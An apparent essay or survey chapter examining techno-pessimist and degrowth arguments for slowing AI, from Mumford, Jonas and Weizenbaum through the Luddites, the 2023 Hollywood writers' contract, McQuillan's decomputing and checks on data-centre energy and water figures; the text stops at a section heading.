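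Defenders of technology reply that critics enjoy the bribe as much as anyone. This charge of hypocrisy is weak, because someone who needs a car in a city planned around cars can still think the city was badly planned, and the difficulty of opting out is part of Mumford's complaint. But the benefits are very large. For most of history nearly half of all children died before growing up, and today fewer than one in twenty do. Mumford acknowledges the system's "many admirable products" and thinks society can keep them if it cuts the system back until it allows "human alternatives, human interventions, and human destinations". His examples are sensible but small: cities where people can walk, births in which the mother has more say, and skilled work that mass production can't do. The examples don't show how society could keep vaccines, which depend on large factories, refrigerated transport and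 trials with thousands of volunteers.

His phrase is also the closest he comes to a rule for telling good tools from bad. Under that rule, we would ask whether people can do the thing another way, step in, and use the tool for their own ends. Mumford tells the story of the astronaut John Glenn, who took over by hand when his capsule's automatic controls failed and came out saying "Now let man take over!" Glenn's rocket was a clear example of authoritarian technics, yet engineers had built in the manual control that saved him.

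The rule is better for judging how a technology is used than for judging the technology itself. A language model passes easily when someone uses it to draft a letter, but fails when an employer uses it to set a warehouse worker's shifts and allows no appeal. So the rule can help a labour inspector, but it is much less useful to a government deciding whether anyone should train the model.

Mumford insists that he is giving a warning, not a prediction. He blames human compulsions older than the wheel rather than any particular invention, so people who understand those compulsions might resist them. This makes him much more hopeful than Ellul.

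### Jonas's rule about bad forecasts

Jonas asked what people ought to do when they can't tell where their inventions will lead. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he observes that older moral rules deal with people who are alive and within reach, such as neighbours. Nobody needed rules about the sea or the distant future, because nobody could do lasting harm to either. The chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* marvels at the humans who plough the earth and net the fish, and assumes that neither the earth nor the fish will ever run out.

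In his view, modern technology has made this outlook obsolete. Its effects reach the whole planet, add up over generations and often can't be undone, so each generation faces an unprecedented situation and learns little from past experience. Technological success also leads to more technology, because people need new inventions to manage the old ones, and they win prestige by inventing. Eventually they come to see invention as humanity's purpose. As a result, people's power to act exceeds their ability to foresee the consequences.

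Jonas thought existing moral philosophy couldn't close the gap. Under Immanuel Kant's test, a rule is acceptable only if everyone could follow it without contradiction, and a generation could enjoy itself and let humanity die out afterwards without contradicting itself. Jonas therefore proposed a further duty not to "compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth". He addressed it to governments more than to private people, whose separate acts rarely have effects on that scale.

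His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979, turns this duty into a rule for handling forecasts. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, quotes its instruction to "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas justifies the rule by the size of the stakes and the poor quality of the predictions. The rule follows from the principle that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, so it does not apply to smaller risks, such as the chance that someone will be hit by a tram if a city builds a new line.

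Jonas's position differs sharply from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. Suppose a technology has a 99 percent chance of doubling everyone's income and a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. An economist would put a value on each outcome, multiply by the probabilities and compare the total with doing nothing. Jonas would reject the technology however large the benefit, including when nobody could say whether the risk was 1 percent or 10.

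Jonas calls his method a "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being an aid to discovery. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas thinks people find out what they value when they recoil from losing it. Anyone facing an armed robber is afraid without trying, but fearing for someone who will live in 2300 takes effort and imagination. Dinneen notes that Jonas worried less about sudden nuclear war, which readily frightens people, than about slow ruin through growing production, consumption and population.

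Jonas's rule, "avoid the worst," gives no answer when every option carries some risk of doom. AI might wipe humanity out, but it might also help stop a plague that would otherwise do so. A defender of Jonas can point out that humanity has survived natural dangers for about 3,000 centuries. If these had carried even a 0.1 percent chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been only about 5 percent. So the natural risk is probably below 0.1 percent per century (ignoring the complication that only survivors can make this calculation), while a new technology has no such record. This is a good reply about plagues and asteroids, but not about dangers that people have already created, such as nuclear weapons.

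The word "essence" in Jonas's rule causes more trouble than "existence". His longest example is a cure for ageing. If people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose those who see it for the first time. He admits to a bias and says he isn't making a prediction. Under his rule, a cure for ageing might still be a threat to humanity, while someone with a different idea of what is essential to human beings would consider it a triumph. Jonas bases his idea in *The Imperative of Responsibility* on metaphysics rather than religion, starting from the claim that a being with purposes is better than one without any. People who don't accept the metaphysics can still accept the part of the rule about extinction.

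Jonas argued that it is unjust to mock alarmists when the disaster they predicted doesn't happen, because "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). This defence works for those who warned about CFCs, since chemists could measure the damage and watch it slow. Without that kind of evidence, an averted disaster looks the same as an imaginary one, so any failed prophet could use Jonas's defence.

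Jonas also wondered whether democracies could impose enough restraint, and considered a benevolent tyranny and even Plato's "noble lie", a falsehood that rulers tell for the public good. Critics called him an eco-authoritarian. Dinneen defends him by reading these passages as further examples of his heuristics of fear, meant to scare people into restraining themselves while they still had the choice. But if Jonas chose his warnings for their effect, readers have some reason to discount them.

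### The shared argument and its weakest premise

The three philosophers disagree about a lot, but an argument runs through all of them:

1. Machines and methods depend on one another, so a society can rarely accept or reject them one at a time.
2. Competition and the pursuit of efficiency drive the growth of the whole system, and nobody can steer it.
3. The effects spread further and last longer than anyone can foresee.
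4. The system destroys things its products can't replace, such as people's control over their own lives, and it could end human life altogether.
5. Technology therefore does, or will do, more harm than good.

Premise 2 is the weakest. Governments have stopped or redirected particular technologies often enough to refute it, and Mumford and Jonas can't fully believe it, since both wrote to persuade people to steer. A weaker claim, that people steer technology with great difficulty and often too late, is plausible and rather worrying for AI, but it doesn't establish that technology as a whole does more harm than good. It does give a reason to restrain the technologies whose mistakes nobody could correct.

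Premise 4 is also open to doubt, because most people who can exchange some self-direction for clean water and antibiotics do. Mumford would say this shows the bribe has worked, but if so, nothing people choose could count as evidence against him.

A techno-pessimist can also drop premise 2 and argue from the harm already done. Industrial societies destroyed whole peoples and species, and they kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after miserable lives. Within a century they have produced several ways to cause a global catastrophe, after some 300,000 years in which humans had none. And because almost nobody measured how happy hunter-gatherers were, it isn't obvious that people today are happier.

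Adding up welfare can also give a positive result. Roughly 5 million people lived just before farming began, with a life expectancy of perhaps 30 years, compared with more than 8 billion now and about 73 years. People alive today can expect around 4,000 times as many years of life in total. To reach a negative result, someone adding up welfare has to think very badly of modern life or give animal suffering a great deal of weight. Someone who thinks it is wrong to destroy a people, whatever the gain to others, will reject the calculation entirely.

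Techno-pessimists who want AI slowed also do not need to argue that it is an exception among technologies, because they would expect AI to be dangerous based on the record of earlier technologies.

### Weizenbaum and Joy on what people should not build

Joseph Weizenbaum applied this kind of argument to computing, his own field. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He was more alarmed when some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients.

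In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should never give computers certain tasks, even if computers could do them. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which draws on the experience of living a human life. He ruled out replacing people with computers in work that calls for respect, understanding or love, such as therapy. He also ruled out any use with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, unless it met a need that nothing else could meet. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would let governments monitor telephone calls cheaply. Weizenbaum also thought computers had arrived just in time to save overgrown bureaucracies that would otherwise have had to change. This is close to Ellul's point that people use more methods to treat the problems that methods cause.

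Law & Liberty's *Transcending Technopessimism* argues against this pessimism. It says that people who complain about biased hiring software forget to compare it with biased managers, whom nobody can audit, retrain or switch off. Humans, like machines, also explain their decisions badly. And often the alternative to a machine is no help at all. There aren't enough therapists, for example, to treat everyone who needs one. The article concludes that people should judge how a tool is used rather than the tool itself.

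The comparison with human error is a good corrective to a lot of newspaper coverage, but Weizenbaum can accept it. He objected to computer therapists and judges even if they performed well, because he thought a patient or a defendant is owed the attention of someone who can understand what is at stake. The shortage of therapists is a harder problem for him. His best answer is that a cheap substitute reduces the pressure to train real ones, but philosophy can't settle whether that is true. The advice to judge only the use also works less well for tools that people can't easily withdraw, such as hospital software that staff could switch off but may not dare to after ten years.

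Speech recognition shows how hard it is to apply Weizenbaum's rule in advance. He was right that it would make surveillance cheaper, but it also let people who can't use their hands write letters and books.

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, argued in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (*Wired*, April 2000) that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons in two ways. Their products might copy themselves, so one accident or attack could spread without limit. They also don't require rare materials or large installations, so a small group could do enormous damage with knowledge alone. Joy called for "relinquishment", which meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge as well as refusing some uses of it. Smith's fear in 2026 of a terrorist who uses AI to design viruses closely resembles Joy's.

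Joy's precedent was the American decision in 1969 to give up biological weapons and the treaty that followed. The precedent is mixed, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that the same knowledge leads to both cures and weapons, and that only a nearly totalitarian state could suppress it. But he accepted narrower limits, such as a ban on self-copying machines that can survive in the natural environment. A narrow ban like this is probably the most defensible form of Joy's proposal, since inspectors need to know what they are looking for. Joy had spent his career building computers and isn't a techno-pessimist by the definition used here.

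### Kaczynski and Anti-Tech Resistance

Joy's essay quotes a passage about people drifting into such dependence on machines that switching them off would be suicide. Joy found it in a book by Kurzweil and was troubled to learn that the passage was by Ted Kaczynski, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1995.

Kaczynski held that nobody can reform the technological system. In his 1995 manifesto, he argued that people can't keep the good parts of technology and drop the bad, because modern medicine, for example, depends on progress in chemistry, physics and computing. In a later book, he added an argument from natural selection. He argued that companies and states that grab power now beat competitors that hold back for the sake of the future, so those that restrain themselves disappear. He concluded that the only solution was a revolution to destroy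 industrial society.

The selection argument repeats the pressure argument but leaves out the exceptions, and it can't explain why states that agreed to give up CFCs have survived. His remedy also fails by his own standard if he cares about harm to people, because synthetic fertiliser feeds roughly half the world's population, and a rapid collapse of industry would kill an enormous number of them.

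Anti-Tech Resistance, which activists founded in France in 2022, takes much of its ideology from Kaczynski. It wants a revolution that makes industrial technology fail in a cascade and returns people to pre-industrial tools. It describes itself as an above-ground movement. Its known actions are protests, conferences, blockades and disruptions, and do not include attacks on people. In November 2024 members blockaded European Cyber Week in Rennes because the event supported both military and civilian AI. In February 2025 they held a counter-summit before the Paris AI Action Summit and disrupted a rival counter-summit whose organisers had invited the mayor of Paris. They reject reformers almost as firmly as they reject the industry. French left-wing and environmental groups have called the movement reactionary.

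### Kingsnorth and Dekeyser on defending the human

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and former environmental campaigner who has joined the Orthodox Church, wrote the most widely read recent version of the case. His *Against the Machine* (2025) draws on Ellul and Mumford. The Machine is his name for the combination of technology, money, state power and an ideology of endless growth. He argues that it has uprooted people from their past, community, place and prayers, and has offered them science, the self, sex and the screen instead. AI seems to him to be what this process was leading to, and he takes seriously the possibility that its builders are summoning something spiritual and malign.

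Few readers who don't share his faith will follow him that far, but his practical advice doesn't require them to. He recommends a kind of asceticism, in which some people give up modern technology as far as they can and others keep using it within firm limits, such as refusing a smartphone or AI. This gives individuals a rule they can use, which may be all he wants, since he has little confidence in political programmes. It doesn't address Jonas's worry, though, because a person who refuses AI faces the same risk from it as everybody else.

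Like Weizenbaum and Jonas, Kingsnorth bases his case on an idea of what human beings really are. The geographer Thomas Dekeyser criticises that basis in *Techno-Negative* (2026), a history of people who refused technology. According to the AI Skeptics Reading Group's *Techno-Negative conclusive reflections* (2026), which the group's organiser wrote before a discussion with Dekeyser, he finds "ontological policing" throughout this history. People who rejected machines defined what counts as human, then used violence against whatever or whoever fell outside that definition. He wants an abolitionism that gives up humanism without becoming inhumane.

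The danger is real, since Europeans long denied other peoples full humanity by claiming they were deficient in reason or civilisation. But Dekeyser's alternative doesn't explain what refusing a machine protects, if not something distinctively human. He could say it protects against suffering or domination, neither of which requires a definition of humanity, and much of Mumford's argument would still hold.

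The AI Skeptics Reading Group also worries about objections that depend on flaws engineers can fix. People who disliked AI images because the hands had six fingers lost that objection when engineers fixed the hands. Weizenbaum's objection has lasted better because he never based it on what computers couldn't do.

### Where religious leaders agree and where they don't

In January 2025 two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. It uses Pope Francis's phrase "the technocratic paradigm" for the habit of treating every problem as one for technical control, which is close to Ellul's idea of technique. Weizenbaum would have agreed with most of its argument that human intelligence belongs to a living body and to relationships with others, and that machines only imitate some of the results of that intelligence.

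Unlike techno-pessimism, the note treats technology as a product of the creativity that God gave human beings. It calls for people to direct AI towards the common good and to remain responsible for what it does. Pope Leo XIV has taken the same position. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers in the industrial revolution, because AI posed similar challenges to dignity and labour. In his World Communications Day message of January 2026, he warned about chatbots that imitate affection, but said the task was to guide digital innovation, not stop it.

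In May 2025 the evangelical pastors Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez led an open letter to President Trump about AI. They welcomed the rapid development of tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but opposed autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their position depends on people still being able to tell the two apart and stop one of them. Jacques Ellul thought it was vain to believe they could.

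## The Luddite and degrowth cases for slowing AI

Gavin Mueller agrees with Ellul that most people have lost control of technology, but he thinks their employers control it. He argues in *Decelerate Now* that companies choose machines partly to gain power over workers. This makes resistance more hopeful than it was for Ellul, because Mueller's readers face specific opponents they can defeat, such as Amazon and Walmart.

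Mueller builds on Karl Marx's remark that one could write a whole history of the inventions made since 1830 to give capital weapons against workers' revolts. Such a machine can still do its job well. If it lets an employer replace a craftsman of ten years' experience with someone who trained for a week, the employer can sack whoever organises a strike.

Mueller argues that workers need change to slow down before they can win much else, because organising takes time. People have to work alongside each other for a while before they discover that they have the same complaint, and longer before they trust each other enough to act on it. Constant reorganisation, which Mueller calls "the digital vortex" after the media scholar Nick Dyer-Witheford, breaks these groups up before they get that far. Stable jobs turn into on-demand work, and managers use software to assign more and more tasks.

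Mueller distinguishes this from the "slow lifestyle" popular among better-off people, such as baking their own bread or turning off their phones at weekends. He rests his case on politics rather than on a claim that fast machines violate human nature, so he avoids the difficulty Weizenbaum, Jonas and Kingsnorth had in explaining what human beings essentially are. But it also means that his main reason for slowing down would disappear if workers could organise quickly. And readers who don't share his hope of ending capitalism can use only the part of his argument about ordinary bargaining, which also takes time.

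Some history supports Mueller's case. Real Life's *Emergency Breaks*, a review of the book from which he adapted his essay, retells his account of how American union leaders after the Second World War left decisions about production to managers and bargained instead over wages, pensions and health care. Employers then used shipping containers and factory automation to scatter production and to threaten workers with closure. Foreign competition and hostile laws also weakened the unions, so technology wasn't the only cause, but a union that bargains only over pay still has little say in how many jobs there will be.

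Mueller also welcomes government measures, including a French law against free delivery of discounted books, which was meant to protect bookshops from Amazon. Amazon responded by charging one cent for delivery. France introduced a minimum fee of three euros on small orders only in 2023.

### What the Luddites wanted

In *Specters of Ludd*, Zachary Loeb recounts that the Luddites began breaking machines only after Parliament had ignored their appeals to protect their trades. They had wide local support and signed themselves "General Ludd", a name anyone could use. They mostly targeted workshops whose owners had used new machines as an excuse to cut wages.

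The Luddites' choice of machines supports the view that they didn't hate machinery. The knitters of Nottinghamshire broke stocking frames, which had been invented in 1589 and on which they earned their own living. They objected to masters who used the frames to make shoddy stockings or who hired people without an apprenticeship. In Yorkshire, the finishers of woollen cloth objected more directly to the machines, because the new shearing frames did their job.

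The phrase "Machinery hurtful to Commonality" comes from a threatening letter sent to a Huddersfield manufacturer in 1812. "Commonality" meant the common people collectively. The writer promised that the Luddites would lay down their arms once Parliament suppressed all such machinery and repealed the law that made frame-breaking a hanging offence. The phrase supplies a test of whether a particular machine harms common people in the hands of its actual owner, so the result can differ between workshops using the same machine.

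The government sent troops, and the courts hanged or transported many of the prisoners. Loeb stresses that this repression ended the movement, and that its members hadn't concluded that breaking machines was pointless. Farm labourers used the same tactic to greater effect in the Swing Riots of 1830.

The Luddites left letters and songs but no manifesto, so later writers have been free to define Luddism in their own ways. In 1990 the psychologist Chellis Glendinning published notes for a neo-Luddite manifesto. She wrote that neo-Luddites were not against technology, but she also proposed dismantling computer technologies and genetic engineering. Mueller's Luddism objects to fewer machines but seeks more ambitious social change. He counts many hackers as Luddites because they use their knowledge of computers to resist the companies that sell them.

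### Merchant and Sadowski on AI

Senator Chris Murphy told graduates at Wesleyan University in May 2026 to resist efficiency, but quickly added that he was not a Luddite. Salon took the disclaimer as proof of how well a two-century smear against the Luddites had worked, and credited the technology journalist Brian Merchant with trying to correct the record in 2023.

Merchant's book *Blood in the Machine* (2023) compares the factory owners of the 1810s with the companies behind ride-hailing apps, automated warehouses and generative AI. He thinks executives can use AI to cut pay or staff as soon as it is cheap and passable, much as masters sold inferior stockings because they cost less to make. People who wait for AI to become good enough to replace a worker are therefore, in his view, looking for the wrong event. The threat of AI alone may hold down a freelance illustrator's fee. Merchant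 has since collected accounts from translators, copywriters and artists who lost work to AI in this way. These accounts are evidence that it happens but not of how often, because people who kept their jobs had little reason to write to him.

In *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (2025), Jathan Sadowski, a social scientist at Monash University, gives the critic two jobs. The mechanic finds out how a system works, and the Luddite asks whose purposes it serves and whether people should take it apart. Sadowski's earlier term "Potemkin AI", for services that companies sell as automatic although hidden workers do much of the job, shows why he wants both. Without knowing how such a service works, customers credit the software with what cheap labour does, and critics attack the algorithm and overlook the workers.

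Both writers think the people who introduce AI at work shouldn't be the only ones who decide how it is used. Neither writer's argument depends on AI being useless or dangerous in itself.

### The Hollywood writers' contract

Film and television writers in the United States put this idea into a contract. On 1 May 2023, the day before they went on strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) published its demands alongside the studios' replies. It wanted three rules on AI:

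- AI could not write or rewrite scripts;
- studios could not use AI text as source material;
- nobody could train AI on scripts that the contract covered.

The second demand was about money, because a writer who adapts existing material can lose credit and pay to its author. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

The strike lasted 148 days. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary (2023), the resulting agreement says that AI can't count as a writer and its output isn't literary material. A studio may generate a draft with AI, but it must disclose that AI wrote it and can't use it to reduce the pay or credit of the person who turns it into a script. Writers may use AI if the company consents, but the company can't require them to. The two sides reached no agreement on training, and the guild reserved its right to object.

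The writers also won a minimum staffing rule. Most series must now hire at least three writer-producers, plus others depending on the number of episodes. Before the strike, the studios had refused to make a counter-offer on staffing. The rule may protect writers from automation as effectively as any clause about AI, because a studio saves less by replacing writers it has to hire anyway.

The first contract to renew these protections runs from May 2026 to May 2030 and keeps all of them, according to the WGA (2026). It also requires companies to notify the guild in writing if they license writers' work to train a commercial generative system, and the guild can then ask to discuss payment. WGA members ratified the contract with 90.38 percent in favour. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the summary fairly light on AI, which seems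 right, since a right to a discussion is much weaker than the ban on training that the guild had asked for three years earlier.

There is also less work to protect. The guild blames an "industry contraction" for the fall in jobs and doesn't attribute it to AI in its account of the deal. The contract controls what a studio may do with AI when it hires a writer, but can't make the studio commission a series. Mueller wanted workers to gain time, but the contract's length is also risky because the writers' terms are fixed for four years while the models keep improving.

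The contract did slow AI, but only one use of it in one industry, and no laboratory had to change its plans. The writers could win it because they had a strong union and acted within months of ChatGPT's release, before studios had come to depend on such tools. Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union.

### What degrowth scholars would change

Mueller saw a possible ally in degrowth, whose supporters also reject rising output as the purpose of an economy. *A call for psychological and behavioural science on degrowth* (Krpan, Basso and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a "democratically planned reduction of unnecessary production and consumption" that puts wellbeing and the health of the planet first. The planning distinguishes it from a recession, in which output falls without anyone choosing what to give up.

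Degrowth scholars began writing about AI late. Matthias Schmelzer, a historian of the idea of growth, and Lange published *The case for AI degrowth* in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) sets out a programme from post-growth economics, a family of approaches that includes degrowth.

O'Neill and colleagues argue that AI can't serve human wellbeing if the economy that produces it doesn't. Companies compete for profit and speed, so they have reasons to neglect safety and replace workers. Besides using less electricity, the proposed remedies include satisficing, which means stopping at a result that is good enough instead of continuing to optimise. A video service built this way would help someone find a film without trying to keep her watching for as long as possible. Another remedy is the "Doughnut",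 the economist Kate Raworth's picture of an economy that meets everyone's basic needs (the inner ring) without exceeding the planet's limits (the outer ring).

They would also cap total resource use, treat AI as a commons, and favour tools that leave people in charge rather than agents that act on their own. If AI displaces large numbers of workers, they want a wealth tax and a universal basic income. They expect that AI could do a lot for medicine and science, and they aren't hostile to it as such.

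O'Neill and colleagues warn that developing very capable AI in a growth economy would amount to training it to pursue exponential growth. This step in their argument is weak because a company's goals differ from its model's goals. A firm that wants to double its revenue can train a model to answer medical questions carefully, and a charity could train a dangerous one by mistake. Their point about competition doesn't depend on this step, but abandoning growth wouldn't end competition, since two governments with stagnant economies might still race for military AI.

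### McQuillan's "decomputing"

Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths in London, wants a sharper break through decomputing, which he defines in *Public policymaking* as "a sociotechnical strategy of reduced dependency on computational scale". He argues that the people a system affects should take part in decisions as fully as possible, and that officials should stop treating calculation as a substitute for judgement.

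His worry about scale is political as well as environmental. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan describes how the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a language model to pick out contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs for cancellation. DOGE had 30 days to go through the department's 76,000 contracts. By the second day the tool was ready, with an instruction to mark contracts related to diversity as "munchable". McQuillan argues that such a takeover was easy because governments had already centralised their records and taught staff to follow orders, so an outsider who got the right passwords could control everything at once.

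That is a good argument against putting all of a state's records within reach of one administrator. It is less clearly an argument against language models, since DOGE could have cancelled contracts with a keyword search. McQuillan adds that AI understands nothing and can't deliver what its makers promise, a claim that has become less plausible as the models have improved. His objection to concentrated power doesn't depend on that claim, and is probably stronger if AI works well.

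McQuillan would keep "convivial" tools, a term from the social critic Ivan Illich for tools that people can use for their own purposes without depending on the experts or institutions behind them. Workers' and people's councils would assess technologies using questions McQuillan borrows from the degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter, such as how a technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things. Union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups could form these councils, which would start by refusing new hyperscale data centres, the very large sites used to train and run the biggest models.

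In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, McQuillan (2026) rejects "digital sovereignty", the hope that Europe could escape American companies by building its own AI, because he thinks it would help the far right. In *Beyond AI*, he considers what should come afterwards and proposes that people reclaim the infrastructure they depend on. He rewrites the Luddites' phrase as a positive aim, "the infrastructuring of the common good".

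| | Would shrink | Would keep | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller | Machines that give employers control over workers | Tools that workers can repair and adapt | Workers, through collective action |
| O'Neill and colleagues | Total resource use, and AI agents | AI that people use as a tool | The public, with AI governed as a commons |
| McQuillan | Hyperscale data centres | Convivial tools | Workers' and people's councils |

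The proposals in the last column differ seriously on whether to rely on the state. A cap on resources needs a state that can measure what companies use and punish those that exceed the limit. McQuillan thinks it is fruitless to appeal to existing authorities because, in his view, technology companies have captured them. But a town council can stop only a data centre proposed in that town, and the company can try the next one. Councils might also vote yes if the site would bring tax revenue and the town needs a school.

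### Checking the energy and water figures

Critics of AI's resource use cite some accurate figures and some inaccurate ones. A March 2025 commentary in Project Syndicate put data centres at 1 to 2 percent of global energy consumption, about the same as the airline industry. That range matches data centres' share of electricity but overstates their share of energy. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. Because electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, data centres' share of all energy was nearer 0.3 percent. Airlines use several times as much. The IEA's figure also covers all data centres, including those that stream films and store email.

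The IEA expected the total to reach about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, just under 3 percent of the world's electricity. Project Syndicate had cited an earlier IEA projection that the total would double by 2026, about four years sooner than in this forecast.

Complaints about data centres' effect on the grid in Dublin or Virginia are much better supported than claims that AI is a main cause of climate change. Project Syndicate correctly reported that data centres used 21 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2023, and the share rose to 22 percent in 2024. New Labor Forum's *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) blames data centres for ending two decades of flat electricity demand in the United States. That is broadly fair, though new factories and electric cars also contributed. The IEA expected data centres to account for nearly half the growth in American electricity demand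 up to 2030, but only about a tenth of the growth worldwide.

Developers' plans are larger still. Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes the Stratos Project in Utah, announced in April 2026, with about 60 buildings and a projected load of 9 gigawatts, twice what the whole state uses now. Running at that level all year, it would consume about 79 terawatt-hours, nearly a fifth of what the world's data centres used in 2024. But companies announce more data centres than they build, so adding up their plans does not give a reliable forecast.

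Some of the best-known figures are out of date. Energy Humanities' *The Energized Enclosure of AI* repeats that training one large language model emits about 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The figure comes from a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell and colleagues for an automated search through many possible designs, a far bigger job than training one model. Google researchers later calculated that the actual search had emitted about one eighty-eighth as much. Yet 300,000 kilograms is too low for a recent model. Meta estimated that training its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, emitted more than 11 million kilograms, based on the power grids it used.

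The same article cites a projection that AI's demand for water could reach half that of the United Kingdom by 2027. This figure counts water that data centres and power stations withdraw, most of which flows back to rivers. Projected consumption, mainly by evaporation, was only about a tenth of the amount withdrawn. Even that could matter a good deal in a dry valley, whatever the global total.

McQuillan's best local example also needs a correction. He writes that the Greater London Authority had to halt applications for new housing in West London because data centres had taken the grid capacity. The shortage was real, and in 2022 the authority warned developers that some projects might wait until the 2030s for a connection. But that was before ChatGPT came out, so the data centres were mostly serving ordinary cloud computing and finance.

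Optimists reply that AI will save more than it uses, by finding better batteries or heating buildings more efficiently. O'Neill and colleagues report that over 80 percent of studies portray AI's environmental effects as positive, but object that most of these studies look at one application at a time and leave out the rebound effect, in which greater efficiency leads people to produce and consume more.

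AI may be a case where greater efficiency leads to greater total energy use. Suppose engineers cut the energy for each answer by 90 percent and people then ask for twenty times as many answers. Total use doubles. Google reported that the energy for a typical text prompt to its Gemini model fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, while its data centres' electricity use had risen 27 percent in 2024. Google was also adding new products and customers, so the efficiency gains may not have caused the rise, but they haven't been enough to keep the total down. This is the reason for a cap on total energy use, which would still let engineers get more computation from each kilowatt-hour but would stop companies from using more kilowatt-hours overall.

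### Objections from the left

Many socialists think Mueller has picked the wrong target. Muldoon (2021), in *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism*, a mostly friendly review, complains that Mueller never makes clear what he means by "technology". Sometimes Mueller writes as if technology generally robs people of control over their lives. At other times he praises people who are selective about it, such as Google employees who refuse military projects or hackers who refit devices. Muldoon concludes that the real target is a way of managing labour, which often involves new machines but is distinct from them. That seems correct, and it applies to AI. A scheduling program might let nurses swap shifts among themselves or let a manager cut their hours without warning, and delaying the program would delay both uses.

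Muldoon prefers the view of Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams that technology is "political but flexible". Srnicek and Williams are left accelerationists, who want to push technology beyond capitalism and put it under common ownership. Despite the similar name, they have little in common with e/acc, whose founders trust markets. Srnicek and Williams accept that some techniques can't be reformed, such as the factory system of Frederick Taylor, who broke skilled jobs into timed movements. But they think most technologies are more ambiguous. A system that centralises decisions helps a private owner, but it could also let the public make those decisions from one place.

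Mueller answers with the Soviet use of Taylorism. Lenin admired Taylor and expected his methods to shorten the working day under socialism, but as Real Life recounts, they helped Soviet managers suppress workers instead. This is strong evidence against assuming that a change of owner is enough to make a technology serve workers, though Srnicek and Williams already concede the example of Taylor's system. It doesn't settle the question for language models, which people can use in far more ways than Taylor's methods.

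Real Life also gives the left accelerationists some credit. The logistics of large companies show that planners can coordinate production on a huge scale without markets, a claim socialists have always had to defend. It is also hard to see how everyone could work less without much of the technology that capitalism has produced. Several of Mueller's own heroes agreed. William Morris wanted machines to shorten working hours, and the Black Panthers called for community control of modern technology.

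Workplace Luddism also has limited reach. Someone who works three fast-food jobs, or lives on disability payments, may have no machine to refuse or colleagues to join them in refusing it. Real Life points out that much of the American left's recent energy has gone into housing, health insurance and policing. It treats these causes as compatible with workplace Luddism, because people who can get health care without a job can take more risks at work.

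The Luddites' test also raises the question of who counts as the commonality. Muldoon cites the Marxist Karl Kautsky's warning that workers with full control of an important industry might raise their own pay and cut output "without troubling about the community". If radiologists could veto software that reads scans, they might do so because it misses tumours or because it threatens their income. A patient who has waited months for a result would want someone else to have a say. Kautsky's answer was to combine workers' control with public bodies that represent everyone. McQuillan's councils could do some of this if they included patients as well as staff.

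Other critics share the Luddites' fears but think that refusing AI leaves it under its owners' control. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centres. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) calls blocking data centres "a tempting shortcut" and argues that building democratic oversight is the harder job. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that oversight takes years to set up and that companies will have finished building by then. The two demands are compatible if the pause lasts until oversight exists, but a pause without that condition only postpones the argument.

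Cecile (2026), a programmer who thinks AI could do terrible harm, argues in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that people can't uninvent it or boycott it out of existence, and can barely regulate it. A boycott does look weak against products that more than a billion people use. Yet the screenwriters only needed a few studios to sign a contract, which suggests that refusal works better when those refusing have something the other side needs.

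Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, object to the slogan itself. They argue that "AI" covers spam filters, weather models and chatbots, and that people who protest against it as a single powerful thing repeat the companies' own advertising. Their advice to name specific systems fits the original Luddites, who targeted particular frames in particular workshops. The drawback for a movement is that a list of objectionable systems is harder to fit on a placard than "stop AI".

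Opponents of data centres face a similar choice. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (Tsui and Martin, 2026) considers the proposal to put data centres in space. Whether or not anyone manages it, the idea shows a weakness in any campaign that objects only to noise, water use and electricity bills. Moving the servers into orbit would remove those objections, but AI would still affect work and the distribution of power.

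### The growth economist's objection and the degrowth reply

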